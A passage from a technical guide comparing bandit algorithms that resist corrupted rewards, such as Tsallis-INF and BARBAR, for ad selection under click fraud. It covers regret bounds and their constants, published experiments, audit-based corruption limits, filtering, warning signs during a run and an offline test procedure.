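Zimmert and Seldin state all their constants. On corrupted rewards, the pseudo-regret of standard Tsallis-INF is at most

Σ (4·log T + 12)/Δ + 4·log T + 1/Δ_min + √K + 8 + 2C.

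Converting to true rewards adds another 2C. With C = 20,000, the limit of 4√(KT) + 1 that holds for any data is lower, at 12,650 clicks, and the conversion adds 40,000, which is most of the figure in the table.

The less noisy version subtracts ½ from an observed loss before dividing by the probability of the draw, then adds the ½ back. It does this only for ads whose probability is at least 16/t in round t, and it uses a step size of 4/√t instead of 2/√t. These changes divide the first sum in the bound by four but add a term of 28K·log T. With ten ads and a million page views, that term is 3,900 clicks, so the less noisy version improves the clean-data bound only when the sum of 1/Δ exceeds about 76. Under heavy corruption, it has the better bound.

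Tsallis-INF has the lowest figures in every column, but they are averages over runs and hold only against a weak adversary. The figures for widened intervals hold in 99% of runs, even against a strong adversary. Widened intervals are therefore safer against someone who edits click records, provided the limit on C is small and reliable.

### When a logarithm beats a square root

Ignoring constants, Σ log T/Δ falls below √(KT) after about 40,000 page views in this example. With constants included, standard Tsallis-INF's logarithmic bound on clean data falls below 4√(KT) after about 76,000 page views. If all nine gaps were 0.05, the Tsallis-INF bound would take about 920,000 page views to do so, nearly the whole run.

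A bound with a squared logarithm takes much longer to fall below √(KT), about 32 million page views for Σ log² T/Δ even without constants. With the large constants in Gupta and colleagues' proof, BARBAR's bound falls below √(KT) only after about 10²¹ page views. For a million page views, the part of that bound that doesn't depend on C is about 30 billion clicks.

### Constants that keep the learner exploring

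BARBAR also contains a large constant factor, λ = 1024·ln((8K/δ)·log₂ T), which is about 12,270 here. In the first epoch the learner plans λ showings of every ad, which takes about 122,700 page views. No gap in this example is above 0.5, so the second epoch also treats all ads equally and lasts for about 490,700 page views. The third would need nearly two million. BARBAR therefore shows the ads at random in equal shares for the entire run, and its estimates would start to affect the shares only after about 2.6 million page views. An adversary with 20,000 units can barely alter this schedule.

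Hu and Chen reduced the factor from 1024 to 256 in BARBAT. With ten ads, BARBAT still divides the first 970,000 page views evenly among them and loses about 163,000 clicks on clean data.

Experimenters use much smaller values of λ, such as the 12 that Xu and Li chose for CBARBAR. With λ = 12, BARBAR's first epoch would take 120 page views, and the learner would lose about 4,700 clicks on clean data if every estimate equalled its expected value. But the guarantee would no longer apply, because the proof requires the random error in each estimate to be at most one sixteenth of the ad's estimated gap. For the best ad, that limit is about 13 standard errors with the printed λ and 0.4 with λ = 12. Setting λ to 700 would make the limit three standard errors, but the learner would still lose about 102,000 clicks. In a run of this length, an operator who wants to use BARBAR has to rely on tests instead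 of the theorem.

The same problem affects linear models. Tani and Futami's formula for the confidence radius contains a factor of 409. With the settings of their simulation, the uncertainty bonus would be thousands of times larger than any mean reward throughout the 5,000 rounds, so the learner would only explore. Their method learned well in the simulation, so they presumably used a smaller radius.

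Side information can help more than a smaller constant. Gupta and colleagues describe versions for operators who know the corruption level, the smallest gap or the best arm's mean reward, and each version reduces the regret due to corruption from order KC to order C. For example, if the operator knows the smallest gap Δ, the learner shows every ad except the previous epoch's winner λ/Δ² times per epoch, and false records cannot change that number.

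### Tests on simulated and real click data

Xie and colleagues ran the most extensive of these tests, on ranked lists. In the simulated data, a platform chose five of 500 items for each of a million users, who clicked on the first item that appealed to them. Each item had a probability between 0 and 0.5 of appealing to a user. The attacker tried to promote the least appealing item by erasing clicks on all others. In the periodic attack, the attacker corrupted 10,000 rounds, left the next 90,000 alone, and repeated the cycle. In the early attack, the attacker corrupted only the first 100,000 rounds. A second test used film ratings from MovieLens, with twice as many rounds and an early attack twice as long. The table gives the regret, averaged over ten runs.

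| Learner | Simulated, periodic | Simulated, early | MovieLens, periodic | MovieLens, early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies, C known | 2,499 | 68,876 | 4,246 | 24,327 |
| Layers, C unknown | 4,930 | 72,468 | 51,246 | 66,342 |
| Best of four standard methods | 23,290 | 81,415 | 79,645 | 92,246 |

The robust methods outperformed the standard ones in every comparison, including those on data from Yelp and the search engine Yandex and those in which the attacker corrupted 5%, 20% or 50% of rounds. Xie and colleagues write that the robust methods' advantage is even larger under the early attack, but this is not true against the best standard method. On the simulated data, the two-copy version's regret was about a ninth of that method's under the periodic attack and 85% of it under the early one. A platform that learned nothing and showed random lists would lose about 205,000 clicks in a million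 rounds, and even the best robust method lost a third as many.

The early attack did not always cause more regret than the periodic one. On MovieLens, two standard UCB variants had lower regret under the early attack, so an operator should test against both attacks.

These results are also weak evidence of how the algorithms perform as printed, because the experiments must have used narrower intervals than those in the paper's theorems. With the theorems' intervals, a learner would have to show all 500 simulated items in turn for roughly 50,000 rounds before it could start eliminating them, and would lose about 10,000 clicks by then. That is four times the total reported for the two-copy version.

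For choosing a single ad, Zimmert and Seldin compared Tsallis-INF with five other learners. On random data with average losses near ½, the less noisy version of Tsallis-INF did slightly worse than Thompson sampling and much better than UCB1 and Exp3. They also tested the learners on data whose mean rewards shifted over time while the gaps between arms stayed the same. There, the regret of UCB1 and Thompson sampling grew almost in proportion to time, and Tsallis-INF clearly outperformed both. Click rates on ads are usually far below 50%, so a platform should repeat the comparison on its own data.

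### Setting a limit on C from audit data

An audit of randomly chosen page views can give an upper limit on C, because C never exceeds the number of corrupted rounds. Suppose auditors examine 10,000 page views and find 20 false ones, a rate of 0.2%. With 95% confidence, the true rate is below about 0.29%, or 2,900 page views in a million. If the auditors recognise only 80% of false records, the limit rises to about 3,600. An audit that finds no false records still leaves a limit above zero, and supporting a limit of 200 takes 15,000 audited page views with none false.

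An audit covers past traffic, and an attacker may not have started yet. The operator should therefore use the worst week on record instead of the average week, and repeat the audit during the run.

The next table shows what happens when the limit is wrong. The middle column gives the typical loss from widened intervals on clean data, which is lower than the guarantee because the guarantee also covers unlucky runs. The last column gives the corruption bots need to make the learner drop every ad except one of the weakest, assuming they click on that ad every time it appears, starting with the first page view.

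| C entered | Clicks lost on clean data | Corruption that defeats the setting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,100 | 160 |
| 200 | 11,100 | 890 |
| 2,000 | 51,900 | 6,100 |
| 20,000 | 165,000 | 54,400 |

If the operator sets the corruption limit too high, the learner explores for too long. With the audited limit of 3,600, it would lose about 85,000 clicks on clean data. Tani and Futami's bound for linear models also grows with the limit the operator enters, regardless of the actual corruption.

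Wang and colleagues warn that the learner may fail completely if the limit is too low. With C set to 200, bots that cannot predict the rotation could defeat the learner by making the first 7,900 page views, or 0.8% of the run. The learner would then show an ad with a 10% click rate until the end and lose nearly 200,000 clicks. This attack needs about three to four times as much corruption as the limit entered, so there is some margin for error. Against a weak adversary, an operator whose audit gives a limit in the thousands would do better with Tsallis-INF, which doesn't need a limit.

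### Filtering first or learning from everything

Many platforms already remove suspicious traffic before they use the data. If a filter catches 95% of 20,000 units of corruption, 1,000 remain, and the guarantee for standard Tsallis-INF improves from 52,700 lost clicks to 8,100. No robust algorithm could achieve that by itself, because its loss must grow in proportion to the corruption that reaches it.

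A filter can also create corruption. Suppose it wrongly discards 5% of genuine clicks on the best ad, perhaps because quick clicks look automated, but keeps all page views without a click. The ad's observed click rate falls from 30% to 28.9%. Over a million displays, the filter removes 15,000 real clicks, and more data does not reduce the bias. The filter should instead accept or reject each visitor using only information from before the ad appeared. If it then wrongly rejects some real visitors, the learner loses data, but the comparison between ads stays fair as long as those visitors have similar tastes to the ones it keeps.

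Filters work best against crude bots that look different from customers. They offer less protection against an attacker who can test what gets through or who spreads fake records thinly over time. They are also unsuitable for holiday shoppers, whose purchases are real. For click fraud, it makes sense to use a filter for the obvious cases and a robust learner for the rest. The operator should then audit the traffic that passes the filter and use the results to set any limit on C.

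Some fraud is detected only days later. A learner that keeps its individual records can then delete the false ones, recompute its averages and restore any ad it dropped because of them. BARBAR discards its records after each epoch, so it cannot correct earlier epochs this way.

### Signs of trouble during a run

In the race, an empty list is the clearest warning, because it means that some layer has dropped the best ad. On clean data, the chance of this is at most δ.

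Comparing the layers' averages is less informative at first. Each layer takes a random share of the rounds, so an early attack distorts all their averages about equally. The averages diverge only after a fast layer has dropped an ad that slower layers still show. If the ad's average was near zero when the fast layer dropped it and has since risen to 30% in a slower layer, the early records were probably false.

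Restarts give similar information. Chen and colleagues' assortment algorithm for an unknown contamination rate restarts when its boldest thread appears to be set for too few outliers. In the example with seven threads, one restart suggests that more than 1.6% of customers are outliers, two suggest more than 3.1%, and three more than 6.3%. Repeated restarts can also mean that the logit model describes the customers poorly.

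Comparing BARBAR's estimates across epochs can give a lower limit on the corruption. Gupta and colleagues' bound limits the error in an ad's estimate to 2C_m/N_m plus an allowance for random error, where C_m is the corruption in the epoch and N_m is the number of rounds. If an ad's estimates from successive epochs of 10,000 and 40,000 rounds differ by 0.12, and the two allowances add up to 0.02, at least 500 units of corruption are needed to explain the remaining 0.10. This calculation is valid only if λ is large enough for the allowances to hold.

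Any platform can also reserve 1% of page views for ads chosen at random and keep these records separate. In the example, this loses about 1,650 clicks. If the learner has settled on one of the weakest ads, the operator should be able to tell from the reserved records after about 120,000 page views. If it has settled on the runner-up, the evidence may still be weak at the end of the run. Bots can reach the reserved page views too, so the operator should compare different periods. If an early favourite does poorly in all later periods, false records probably put it ahead.

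### A test procedure

An operator can test a learner on old data before it goes live:

1. Choose a period of logs that has passed a careful audit. A log contains only the response to the ad that the platform displayed. If the platform displayed the ads at random in equal shares, the test can step through the log and use a record only when the learner picks the same ad. With ten ads this uses about one record in ten, so a test of a million rounds needs ten million page views. Otherwise, estimate each ad's click rate and simulate the clicks.
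2. Run the learner on the clean data. Include an even rotation, a standard method such as UCB1, and Tsallis-INF for comparison.
3. Add corruption at several levels, such as 200, 2,000 and 20,000 units. Use both boycott bots that target the best ad and click bots that favour a weak one.
4. At each level, place the same amount of corruption at the start, after the learner has settled on an ad, and in regular bursts. For BARBAR and its successors, also concentrate it in one late epoch, which is the worst case that Gupta and colleagues constructed. If an attacker could edit records after seeing the ad, add an attack that changes only the ads shown.
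5. Repeat each test with different random draws, and record the worst runs as well as the average. If none of 300 runs fails, the failure rate is below 1% with 95% confidence.
6. Plot regret on true rewards against C, with a separate line for each attack. For an algorithm that adds the cost of corruption, the line should be nearly flat at first and then rise in proportion to C. A sudden jump marks the amount of corruption at which the learner settles on the wrong ad.
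7. Adjust constants such as λ on one part of the logs, then test the chosen values on another part with attacks that played no role in the tuning.

The operator can then mark the audited limit on the plot. If a line jumps before it reaches that mark, the learner needs wider intervals, a better filter in front of it or a different algorithm. If every line stays low well beyond the mark, the operator can try narrower intervals or a smaller λ to lose fewer clicks on clean days.
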